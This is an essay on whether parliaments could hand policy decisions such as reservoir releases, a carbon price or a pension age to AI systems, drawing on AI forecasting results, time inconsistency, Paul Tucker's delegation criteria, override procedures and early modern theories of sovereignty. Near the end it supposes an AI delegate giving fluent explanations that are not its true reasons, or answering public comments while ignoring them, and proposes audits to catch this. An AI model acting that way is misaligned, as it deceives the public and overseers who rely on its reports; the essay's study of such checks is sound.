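The forecasting site Metaculus keeps its human scores current by having professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. Its staff write the questions by hand, and some require a number instead of a yes or no (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points a question. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts their lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, far too little to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals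 still did better than every individual bot. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

AI now forecasts events a few months away about as well as the best people do. The foresight argument doesn't require AI to be that good, because it compares AI with ministers and voters. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tim Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that political experts were no more accurate than chimpanzees throwing darts. AI forecasts are also faster and cheaper. Superforecasters may charge more than $10,000 and take a week over a question that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, answers in ten minutes for a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups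 are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a competitor of FutureSearch, has already worked for the British government.

Ministries that buy all their forecasts may, however, lose the benefits of making them. Harford points out that forecasting makes experts and officials think together about what they don't expect. He also cites a finding by Tetlock and his colleagues that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation.

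### Forecasting a policy that nobody has tried

A minister considering a pension reform needs to know what will happen if parliament passes it and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

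Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about a policy's effects. Parliaments tend to raise the pension age when public finances are bad, and bad finances make pensioners poorer in other ways. A forecaster could correctly predict more poverty after the pension age goes up, even if the change itself kept poverty lower than it would otherwise have been. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* also distinguishes correlation from cause. The company offers causal forecasts only under four assumptions, including a sole decider and a decision that is hard to reverse. Legislation fits these two poorly, because hundreds of legislators vote on a statute and the next parliament can repeal it.

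The best evidence that AI can forecast causal effects comes from economic experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the published plans of experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. Nearly all the experiments were randomised trials, which decide by lot who receives a treatment. She measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies between people. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing zero. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of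 the six models, the actual share was within the margin of error of 80 per cent.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Researchers had described each experiment in detail, and forecasts tended to be better when the descriptions were longer. Vivalt did not put the same questions to human forecasters. A trial that gives cash to a thousand households also leaves the rest of the economy largely unchanged, whereas a new pension age changes the job market for everyone, and no parliament will assign pension ages at random to test their effects.

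Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict which of China's flexible workers enrol in a pension. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy, using data from a 2019 household survey. But those workers were responding to rules already in force, so the score is weak evidence that the model could predict enrolment under new ones. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published research about policy and found that the models systematically failed on counter-intuitive cases, which are the ones where a minister most needs advice.

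More capable models do not always forecast better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed 27 models the early stages of 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The more capable models generally forecast worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. They recognised the exponential growth and projected it further, so their high estimates were much too high when it stopped. When infections rose in a straight line before the fall, the more capable models did better (+0.61). More capable models also did worse at forecasting American house prices three years ahead from the end of 2005, before the crash. Telling the models what the numbers measured solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. One Claude model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the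 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend to a figure about seven million times too high. More recent models may do better. But a policy stopped the growth in the simulated epidemics, and a government wants its forecaster to foresee such changes.

People also change their behaviour when they know the policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies, and it is now called the Lucas critique. The models were based on how people had behaved under past policies, so their predictions were reliable only if people would behave the same way under new ones. Suppose the records show that drivers buy only slightly less petrol when its price rises. They may have kept buying it because they expected the price to fall again. If parliament announces a carbon price that will rise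 every year, the same drivers may buy electric cars, and a system that relies on the old records will then set the carbon price too high.

Unlike those statistical models, a language model can take expectations into account, and Vivalt's results suggest it can sometimes predict responses to something new. But the people it regulates will also study how it responds. If steelmakers learn that the system lowers the carbon price whenever factories announce closures, they have a reason to announce closures to get a lower price.

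### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The clearest scheme for separating the choice of goals from predictions is futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare that might combine income, health, leisure and the state of the environment. When someone proposes a policy, speculators bet in one market on what the measure will be if the country adopts the policy, and in another on what it will be if the country doesn't. Once the country decides, traders get their money back in the market for the option it didn't choose. If traders put welfare at 104 with a carbon price and at 101 without one, the carbon price becomes law.

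Hanson designed futarchy for human traders, but AI would probably do much of the betting today. A co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems will soon dominate the consumer prediction markets. A futarchy would then delegate to AI, while the people's representatives set the goal.

The measure of welfare is the scheme's weakest part, because representatives would need a common unit for everything they care about. If they left out something that is hard to measure, such as the dignity of old people, the markets would approve policies that sacrificed it. People also discover what they value by arguing about particular policies, so they can't finish voting on values before the betting starts.

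Another objection is that a rich trader could get a law passed by pushing up its price. Hanson replies that a distorted price offers easy profits to anyone who corrects it, so manipulators would mostly lose money to better-informed traders. This is plausible for a busy market but much less so for one that few people follow.

Conditional bets, like conditional forecasts, don't separate causation from correlation. Hanson has suggested rejecting a small share of approved policies at random to give traders a fair comparison. That would help, but a government would have to explain why it had rejected a good law at random. Long delays are also a problem because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, few gamblers will wait fifty years to be paid. The wait wouldn't deter AI forecasters, but their fifty-year forecasts would still take fifty years to check.

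### Houses on the flood plain

Even a government that could perfectly predict the effects of every policy would make some bad decisions. Kydland and Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) for a government that shares its citizens' goals. It happens because a policy that was best to announce may no longer be best to carry out, a problem called time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain. They give no figures, but suppose that building on the plain gains residents 2, that a flood is sure to come and would cost them 10, and that a levee would prevent the damage and cost the state 6. The totals for society are then:

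| | State builds the levee | State refuses |
|---|---|---|
| People build on the plain | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| People build elsewhere | −6 | 0 |

The best result is 0, with no houses on the plain and no levee, so the government announces that it will not protect anyone who builds there. But once the houses stand, society loses 4 with a levee and 8 without one, so the government builds the levee. People foresee this and build, expecting to gain 2 while the state pays for their protection, and society loses 4. If they believed the government would refuse to protect them, they would expect to gain 2 but lose 10, and would stay away.

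Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this example considers the whole future each time it decides. By then, however, people have already acted on what they expected it to do, so better forecasting would not solve the problem. An AI system that chose the best action at each moment would also build the levee, as would a futarchy whose traders began betting after the houses were built. A very good reservoir system could even make matters worse, because the better it protects the land downstream, the more people will build there.

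The simplest remedy is a law against building on the flood plain, which needs no delegate. A binding rule against rescuing flood victims would also work, but it would sometimes be cruel. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods and one day sweeps away people's homes. A strict rule would leave those people without help, although they took no foolish risk. An intelligent delegate might be able to follow a more detailed rule, helping people who had no warning and refusing those who gambled on a rescue. But every exception would give people another reason to build on the plain and hope that they qualify.

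A carbon price raises the same problem. A steelmaker that expects the government to cut the price before the next election will keep its old furnace rather than invest in a clean one that lasts twenty years. A high price then puts jobs at risk without reducing emissions much, so the government has a good reason to cut it. Similarly, workers who expect parliament to postpone a rise in the pension age save too little to retire before the new age, and parliament then postpones the rise to spare them.

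### The conservative central banker

Delegation became a popular answer to time inconsistency because of inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

*u* = *u*ₙ + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*ₙ is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, λ is 0.5, and society's loss is *x*² + 8*u*. A government that takes expectations as given will raise inflation to 2 per cent, where the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit from the resulting fall in unemployment. But people expect this, so unemployment stays at 5 per cent and the country has 2 per cent inflation without any benefit.

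In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. With the figures above, if the banker gives inflation four times the weight that society does, inflation would be 0.5 per cent and unemployment would still be 5 per cent. The drawback comes when the economy suffers a shock, such as a sudden rise in oil prices, because a banker who cares only about inflation will do too little for people who lose their jobs. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore gives inflation more weight than society does, but still gives some weight to unemployment.

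Software fits this scheme better than a person does in one way. A government has to guess how much a candidate dislikes inflation, and the candidate may change his mind, but the government can specify in a program how much weight to give inflation. The public must still believe that ministers won't rewrite the program before an election, and a commitment that firm is hard to reconcile with parliament's right to take the power back.

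Time inconsistency is not a sufficient reason to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini note that taxation and public spending suffer from it too, yet societies rarely hand them to independent bodies. In 1999 the Business Council of Australia proposed that an independent agency set taxes within limits fixed by the legislature. Such schemes have made little headway, partly because politicians like to keep the power to reward supporters. Voters also have a good reason to keep taxes in elected hands, since taxes determine who pays for everything else the government does.

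### People who have no vote yet

The flood plain problem arises even when everyone wants the same thing, but another version of the commitment argument starts from a conflict of interest. People born in 2060 will live with today's emissions and inherit today's pension debts. They can't vote now, so a parliament that neglects them may still be serving its voters faithfully.

Several countries have tried to give future people a voice. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but not overrule them. Other proposals go further. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested letting supporters of environmental sustainability elect representatives of future generations to reserved seats in parliament. Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a philosopher, would let a third of legislators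 delay a bill until after the next election if it threatens serious harm to future people. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents vote on behalf of their children, which would help children but not people who haven't been born yet.

All public bodies that represent future generations survive only as long as living voters tolerate them. Israel let its parliamentary commission for future generations lapse after one five-year term, and Hungary merged its commissioner's office into the general ombudsman's in 2012. An AI system with a mandate to protect future people would be just as easy to abolish.

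An AI system would have no special information about what future people will want. Some of their interests are safe to assume, such as a habitable climate and a solvent state, and the system could estimate how each bill affects those. It is much harder to predict whether people in 2060 will want to retire early or work into their seventies. The system also couldn't determine how much weight parliament should give future people relative to people alive now, which economists usually express as a discount rate.

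### Binding oneself and binding others

Defenders of commitment often cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster made the story a model of rational self-control, in which a person who knows he will be weak later restricts his choices now. On this view, a parliament that hands the carbon price to an AI system is restricting its own choices before the next election tempts it to change course.

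But the electorate of 2040 will differ from today's, because some current voters will have died and some children now in primary school will be voting. Even among people who vote both times, those on the losing side never agreed to be bound. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster himself came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses, arguing that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after nineteen years.

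The political theorist Stephen Holmes answers Jefferson in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988), arguing that constitutional rules empower later generations as well as restrict them, much as the rules of grammar make it possible to say something. Voters in 2040 can choose a government only because earlier generations established elections, protected the opposition and kept courts independent. A generation that had to set all this up again would have little time to govern. Constitutions can also make promises credible. The economist David Henderson describes the US Constitution and the independent judges who enforce it as one way to handle the problem that Kydland and Prescott identified.

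Holmes's reply works well for rules that keep self-government going, such as a ban on cancelling elections, but much less well for a particular carbon price or pension age. Later voters can govern themselves without either, and may reasonably want to change both.

Defenders of the carbon price can answer that leaving it to each parliament also binds later voters. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and no vote in 2040 can immediately remove what people emitted in 2030. If today's voters must restrict later ones either way, a carbon price restricts them less than a warmer climate would, because a later parliament can repeal the price.

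Future voters can also inherit an empty pension fund, so the same reasoning supports some restraint on pensions. It doesn't support fixing the pension age, because a later parliament could also fill the gap with higher contributions or smaller pensions. Pensioners can also vote for a timetable that raises the age gradually over forty years without having to work longer themselves, while many of the people who would have to are still at school and have no vote on the bill.

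## Tests for lending power to unelected bodies, applied to AI

Central banks and regulators can keep their policies when the government changes, because parliaments have put them beyond ministers' daily control. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives the most detailed account of when this is right in *Unelected Power* (2018). The book has "delegation criteria" for whether to hand over a decision, and "design" rules for setting up the body that receives it.

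Tucker wrote these tests for independent agencies, by which he means agencies that control their own policy instruments, have heads with secure jobs and don't need a vote on their budget every year. An office that takes instructions from a minister is not independent, however expert it is. A parliament could put an AI system in either position. If a minister can redirect the system at any time, voters can hold the minister responsible for its decisions, and efficiency may be reason enough to use it. The commitment argument requires a system that ministers can't redirect at will, which would have to pass Tucker's tests.

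### Why expertise is not enough

Tucker agrees that powerful agencies need to know more than politicians do, but he rejects the traditional argument that this knowledge entitles them to decide. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. The advice would be just as good, and voters could see when a minister ignored it.

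However, Tucker's main reason for delegating is to make a government's promises believable, which advice can't do. He doesn't think this reason is sufficient either. Governments struggle to keep promises in every field, so a state that delegated for this reason alone would delegate almost everything. The economist Alan Blinder floated a similar idea in the 1990s, and Tucker's other criteria are meant to prevent such broad delegation.

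### The seven criteria

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if it can meet seven conditions:

1. It can specify the goal. American law tells the communications regulator to serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", which would justify almost any decision. An agency that has promised something so vague has hardly promised anything.
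2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation or more banking crises.
3. The government has a problem committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
4. People can be confident that the policy instruments will work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge how well it uses them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and its choices will not shift the balance of political power. Tucker's examples of what to keep in elected hands are tax and social security.
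6. The legislature has committees able to oversee the agency's work and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement still makes sense. An agency may be doing a good job that no longer needs doing.
7. Society can give office-holders the esteem that binds them to the goal.

The seventh condition explains why the others have any effect. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), Tucker complains that economists who follow Kydland and Prescott recommend rules without explaining why anyone would stick to them. His own explanation develops Alesina and Tabellini's ambitious bureaucrat. An official who wants the respect of colleagues and the public more than popularity or a better job will keep to the mandate, because both groups would think less of anyone who abandoned it.

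Suppose first that each of the three bills handed its decision to a human agency. The verdicts would be roughly these:

| Criterion | Reservoir releases | Carbon price | Pension age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear goal | Yes: river levels and stored water are measurable | Yes: the law already sets an emissions target | No: "fair and affordable" has no agreed measure |
| 2. Stable preferences, major cost | Yes: nobody wants floods or dry taps | Doubtful: parties still dispute the target | No: parties and generations disagree |
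| 3. Commitment problem | Slight: few people plan around next week's releases | Yes: firms invest only if they expect the price to last | Yes: workers save according to the age they expect |
| 4. Sound instruments, outside experts | Yes: the gates work, and hydrologists can check their use | Mostly: a higher price cuts emissions, but economists dispute by how much | Partly: actuaries can check the savings but not the fairness |
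| 5. No big distributional or value choices | Yes, if the statute fixes the flood space and who goes short in a drought | Only if parliament decides the compensation | No: the decision is mostly about who pays |
| 6. Legislature can oversee | Yes: it can examine each flood and drought | Yes: it can compare emissions with the target | No: it has no standard to apply |
| 7. Esteem | Yes: engineers respect a good safety record | Probably: economists would watch it as they watch a central bank | Weak: people don't agree on what success would be |

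The pension bill fails badly, even though it has a real commitment problem. The reservoir bill meets every criterion except commitment, so Parliament can still delegate water releases but has little reason to protect the delegate from ministers. An ordinary public body could run the dam using software that the engineer on duty could overrule. Only the promise to keep the statutory flood space empty needs protection, because farmers will want to fill that space in a dry August.

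The carbon price is the hard case. Tucker contrasts environmental policy, whose support he describes as "fractured", with financial stability. He was writing about the United States, and a country where every large party had voted for the emissions target would come closer to passing the test. But politicians risk very little by voting for a distant target, and they may stop agreeing on it when faced with the carbon price needed to meet it.

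### When the delegate is software

An AI system does not seek esteem, so no AI delegate can meet the seventh criterion as Tucker wrote it. If all seven criteria are necessary, this rules out every independent AI agency. In a review of *Unelected Power*, the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster (2020) counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions in Tucker's principles as a whole, and finds it implausible that failing any one of them makes an agency illegitimate. He suggests treating them as jointly sufficient, so that an agency that met them all would be safe from the usual objections, but one that missed a few might still be acceptable.

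On that reading, an AI could keep to its objective without caring about esteem, because well-built software pursues its objective until somebody changes it. The officials, suppliers and ministers who could change it would still need a reason to leave it alone. Professional pride might restrain them, as it restrains central bankers, but only if outsiders can see what they do. The statute would therefore have to require a public record of every change to the model, its instructions and its data.

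The fourth criterion also becomes harder to meet. When a central bank raises interest rates, economists elsewhere can study the same figures and dispute its reasoning. If a carbon-pricing system built on a neural network raises the price by 12 per cent, they can dispute the increase but may have no way to discover why the system produced that figure. The supplier may also claim that the model is a trade secret. Software does have one advantage over a central banker, because researchers with a copy of the system and its data could rerun any decision, changing one figure at a time. Tucker already wants agencies to publish data for independent research, and a statute could extend this to the system itself.

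Legislators have to understand the arrangement as well. Tucker quotes a British MP, George Mudie, who told the governor of the Bank of England in 2011 that all his committee could do was ask simple questions and listen to erudite explanations. "What good is that sort of accountability to elected politicians?" Mudie asked. Tucker would have legislators enact only what they could explain to a voter. He expects they could explain an inflation target, but not the equilibrium real interest rate on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend.

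An emissions target passes this test easily, but software needs more exact instructions than a statute usually gives. Someone has to specify how bad it is to miss the target by a million tonnes, and how much a cost in ten years matters compared with one today. Those numbers are as much a part of the mandate as the target, and the members who vote for the bill should be able to explain them.

Tucker's design precepts also call for a committee whose members have equal votes, rather than a single decision-maker. A committee disperses power and lets the public see disagreement. Its members can also stop one another from replacing the legislature's goals with their own. If nine members are each right about a yes-or-no question 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If the nine are copies of one AI model that always make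 the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

Actual committees fall between these extremes. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so a vote among copies would remove some random errors, but it would leave any that come from their common training. Human members also share textbooks and forecasts. Models from several companies would make a better committee than copies of a single model, although they learn from much of the same text. Before relying on their votes, a parliament should measure how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

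Tucker would stagger the members' terms and require more than one elected politician to approve appointments, so that nobody can fill a committee with allies. Updating a model is like replacing the whole committee at once. A statute can likewise require both the minister and a parliamentary committee to approve a new version. In place of staggered terms, the old and new versions could run side by side for a year, with the differences in their prices on public record.

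### Hard to overrule, but not impossible

The foresight argument needs a delegate that is hard to overrule, but democratic control requires that the people's representatives can still overrule it. A steelmaker thinking of buying a clean furnace, for example, has no reason to trust a carbon price that a minister can easily cut next spring. But voters want an elected government to be able to cut the price if the policy turns out badly, and if nobody can change it, parliament has given the power away permanently.

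Tucker would let elected politicians overrule an agency but make it politically damaging to do so. In his essay in *Unelected power* (Bisoni, Carletti and colleagues, 2021), a conference volume about his book, he recommends delegating through ordinary legislation. Parliament can then amend or repeal the law at any time, but a government that has publicly made much of the agency's independence will suffer politically for ending it. If ministers are to have a power to overrule particular decisions, his precepts require the statute to grant it explicitly and ministers to use it openly.

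Some invented figures show how this could satisfy both the steelmaker and the voter. Suppose a government would gain 3 units of political advantage by cutting the carbon price before an ordinary election, and 10 by cutting it during a gas crisis. The government overrules the system whenever it would gain more than it would lose by doing so.

| Way of overruling | Cost to the government | Before an ordinary election (gain 3) | In a gas crisis (gain 10) |
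|---|---|---|---|
| Private telephone call | 1 | Cuts the price | Cuts the price |
| Public override under a statute | 5 | Leaves it alone | Cuts the price |
| Constitutional amendment | 50 | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Only the public override distinguishes between the two situations. The steelmaker can expect the price to survive elections, and voters can still get relief in an emergency.

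Australia has had an override of this kind for its central bank since 1959. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, describes the procedure. The treasurer and the bank must first try to agree. If they can't, the bank gives the treasurer a written statement of its view. The treasurer may then recommend a policy to the governor-general, who decides it on the advice of ministers. The treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility, and the bank must follow the policy. The treasurer then puts the order, the government's explanation and the bank's statement before both houses of parliament.

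No Australian government has used its power to override the central bank. A 2023 review recommended abolishing the power, partly because a government might use it or threaten to. The Labor government introduced a bill to do so, but the Greens opposed it, the conservative opposition withdrew its support, and the power remained. The bank's governor, Michelle Bullock, said during the debate that the bank was already independent with the power in place. The bank has also pursued an inflation target of 2 to 3 per cent since the 1990s. This is good evidence that an override needn't destroy a commitment, although it comes from a country where both main parties wanted low inflation.

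Politicians have found the power to override the bank useful without exercising it. In 1982 John Howard, later prime minister, raised the possibility of an override to make the bank release funds for home loans, and the bank gave way. In the late 1980s Paul Keating, as treasurer, threatened an override to get interest rates raised, whereas the theory of time inconsistency predicts that politicians will want them lower. Morris values such threats because they force both sides to talk. But they are a problem for anyone relying on a commitment, because a private threat can change policy without the publicity that deters politicians from using an override.

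An AI system can't be intimidated, but a minister could press the agency or company that maintains it to change a setting. The carbon price would then fall without an order that parliament could see. To expose such changes, the statute would have to treat any unscheduled change to the system's objective, data or version as an override, with the same duty to explain it in public.

How much an override hurts a government politically also depends on voters. A government that overruled a central bank might alarm lenders and anyone with savings. One that overruled a carbon-pricing system three months before an election would make petrol cheaper, and might gain votes by doing it openly. The political loss in the table would then become a gain, and the carbon price would not survive even an ordinary election. Tucker's override therefore protects a policy only if much of the public would object to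 abandoning it, so his second criterion applies here too. Parliament could add an obstacle by requiring its own vote as well as the cabinet's decision. Stasavage and Keefer, whom Morris cites, found that independent central banks reduce inflation more effectively in countries where several political actors hold vetoes.

Putting the system in the constitution would protect the carbon price better but make the system harder to control. Tucker's rule is that the harder an arrangement is to change, the narrower the delegate's mandate should be. He thinks the European Central Bank breaks this rule. Its independence rests on a treaty that is almost impossible to amend, yet it has taken on more than a normal central bank because the euro area has no elected treasury. An AI system with a broad mandate and constitutional protection would break the rule in the same way.

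The override does better at preserving democratic control, at least in law. Parliament can repeal the statute at any time, and ministers can act sooner. But even ministers couldn't act in time at the reservoir, where a storm may leave only twenty minutes. Tucker's precepts for emergencies require the law to settle in advance who may do what, and here the law could let the engineer overrule the system at once and explain afterwards. Since the reservoir has little commitment problem, an easy override loses almost nothing. Legal control can still weaken in practice. The political theorist Leah Downey, whose work Morris summarises, wants governments to review the terms of central bank independence regularly so that their authority doesn't "atrophy".

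### Whether central banks pass the tests

Tucker's critics doubt that central banks, his best example, meet his fifth criterion. A central bank fights inflation by raising interest rates, which slows the economy and puts some people out of work. Morris argues that this moves wealth from workers and borrowers to banks and the owners of capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks also bought bonds and other assets on a huge scale, a policy called quantitative easing. According to van 't Klooster's review, the Bank of England estimated that this policy made the poorest tenth of British households about £3,000 better off and the wealthiest households an average of £350,000 better off.

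Tucker replies that central banks enriched some people as a side effect, not by choice, and that elected governments could have used taxes and spending to offset the results. That is a fair defence of an agency with only one way to reach its goal, but it is weaker for an agency that must choose among several ways, each with different losers.

Central banks are often in that position. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, traces the steps that turn a mandate into policy, from defining the objective and choosing a strategy to setting an interest rate and trading in the markets, and finds important choices at every step. American law, for example, requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but does not specify what to do when these goals conflict. The Federal Reserve also chose its own 2 per cent inflation target.

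A carbon-pricing system would face similar choices even if parliament had settled all the compensation. It could meet the same target with a high price now, which burdens today's drivers, or with a lower price that rises steeply later, which burdens people who are still at school. Parliament would have to set the rough path of the price and leave the system to make small adjustments around it, a much more modest delegation than the bill first proposed.

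Critics disagree about what should follow from central banks' failure to pass the test. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, Dietsch (2019) argues that applying the criterion strictly would mean ending central bank independence, which he considers as undesirable as leaving the distributional effects unchecked. He looks for other institutional ways to manage those effects. Morris would keep both the bank's independence and the government's power to overrule it. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, van 't Klooster argues that governments may delegate even political choices if doing so serves their ultimate economic aims. That test fits existing central banks better, but it would also allow much more delegation. A government whose main aim was sound public finances could use it to justify delegating decisions about the pension age.

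Others think Tucker's tests already legitimise too much. Radix's *Democracy or Technocracy?* objects that Tucker remains convinced of the model of independent agencies and offers only incremental, technocratic repairs. Morris argues that independence can lock in one side's economic policy while presenting it as neutral expertise. Bills of rights also take decisions away from majorities, but she argues that they do so to protect vulnerable minorities, whereas an independent central bank protects people who are already powerful. Independence also lets politicians avoid answering for decisions. When a journalist asked Howard about a rise in interest rates in 2003, he answered, "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision".

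Tucker's list does less to justify existing agencies than these critics suggest. He uses it to argue that technocrats should retreat somewhat, and he condemns the American consumer finance regulator for having vague objectives and giving one person too much power. The stronger objection is that applying the list requires someone to judge which distributional choices are "big" and which preferences are "reasonably stable", and a government that wants to delegate will interpret these terms generously. In the admiring review *Unelected power* (2018), Baltensperger warns that such principles are easier to state than to apply.

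Tucker concedes that politics and administration have no clear boundary, and that only politics can determine what counts as political. This is one reason he requires public debate before any delegation. In an AI system, the boundary may lie in the settings. The amount of flood space is a number in a configuration file, and so is the weight the carbon-pricing system gives to costs in 2060. Members of parliament, including the opposition, should see a list of these numbers before anyone labels them technical.

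### What administrative law adds

Caputo takes his lessons for AI from American administrative law, which courts and Congress use to control agencies with greater expertise than their own. He writes about governing AI itself, such as deciding when a company must test a model for dangerous abilities, but most of the rules would also suit a carbon-pricing system. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies must consult the public before making rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them, and by analogy, an AI system should not have the last word on what its mandate means.

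Caputo and Tucker disagree about how well some of these tests work. Tucker thinks American judges have reduced the intelligible principle to opaque terms of art, and he wants independent agencies to have objectives that the public can monitor. Caputo also treats superior competence as a good reason to rely on an agency or an AI system, while Tucker asks why the competent body should decide instead of advising. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system works out a safety threshold, but an accountable person may still have to accept or reject it. The AI system's role there is drafting, which doesn't require an independent agency.

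Administrative law is more useful once a parliament has decided to delegate. Courts often can't tell whether an agency's decision was correct, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's workings will eventually make this check more reliable for AI than it is for people. Until they do, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a model's true reasons, because a language model can write one for almost any carbon price. Rerunning the decision with different inputs is a better test. If the system attributes a rise in the carbon price to cheap gas, the auditors can give it a higher gas price and see whether the rise disappears.

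Auditors could test public consultation in the same way. An AI system could answer forty thousand comments on a proposed carbon price in an afternoon, politely and in detail, without letting any of the comments affect the price. Auditors could run the system once with the comments and once without them, and publish both prices.

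## What the people keep when they delegate government

Tucker's tests concern when a parliament may delegate power to an unelected body. But the people who elect a parliament delegate its power to it, and its right to repeal a statute protects them only as long as they can replace the parliament. A democracy that delegates decisions to an AI system must therefore decide what the people themselves must keep. Philosophers worked out much of the answer between 1566 and 1762, when they were writing about delegation to kings, dictators and councils of nobles.

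### Sovereign and government

The French jurist Jean Bodin was the first to insist that who is sovereign in a state and who governs it are separate questions. He drew the distinction in a 1566 book on the study of history, according to *The Sleeping Sovereign* by the historian of political thought Richard Tuck. Ten years later, in *Six Books of the Commonwealth*, Bodin defined sovereignty as the highest, absolute and perpetual power over the citizens of a state.

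"Perpetual" is the important word here. In an emergency, the Romans sometimes gave a dictator almost unlimited power for up to six months. Bodin argued that the dictator was never sovereign, because his power ended on a date that others had set. He compared people who hold such power to people who borrow property, which still belongs to the lender.

Whether the people remain sovereign depends less on how much power they delegate than on who can end the delegation. An AI system that set every tax in a country for five years would have broad but temporary power, like a dictator appointed for a fixed term. A system that set a single tax forever, with nobody able to stop it, would have narrower power, but the people could never take it back.

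### Hobbes's sleeping monarch

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes preferred monarchy to democracy, but he gave one of the clearest accounts of how a people can appoint a ruler and stay in charge. In *De Cive* (1642), he argues that individuals become one people when they can meet and decide by majority vote. They keep supreme power only while the day and place of their next meeting are publicly known. Otherwise they will meet in factions or not at all, and a scattered crowd can't decide anything. They must also meet often enough that no danger can arise in between, or else leave someone in charge until they meet again, so Hobbes's democracy can delegate from the start.

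He then imagines that the people give power to one man for a limited time, such as his lifetime, and go home. He distinguishes four ways of doing this and compares each with a monarch who leaves someone else in charge.

| What the people arrange before they go home | The monarch in the comparison | Who ends up sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| No further meeting | Falls asleep for ever, having left someone in charge until he wakes | The ruler, who can also choose his successor |
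| A meeting at a fixed time and place after the ruler's death | Sleeps for a while, then wakes and takes his power back | The people, who own the power while the ruler uses it |
| Meetings at fixed times while the ruler is in office | Stays awake while someone else does the work | The people, who can dismiss the ruler early |
| Meetings only when the ruler calls them | Can't wake unless the person in charge agrees | The ruler, immediately |

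If the people disband without arranging another meeting, they cease to exist as a body. Hobbes thinks the ruler owes it to them to prevent chaos at his death by either fixing a meeting or naming an heir, whichever he chooses.

If the people have fixed a meeting for after the ruler's death, they need no new agreement to resume power, because it was always theirs. The ruler was like someone with the use of a house for life, who can live in it but not leave it to his children.

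Hobbes uses Rome's dictators as an example of a ruler whose people continue to meet, and he calls such a ruler the people's chief officer, not a monarch. In 217 BC, while the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus was still in office, the Romans gave his deputy equal power.

The people are worst off when they can meet only if the ruler summons them. Even if he promised to summon them regularly, Hobbes considers the promise worthless, because the body that received it no longer exists.

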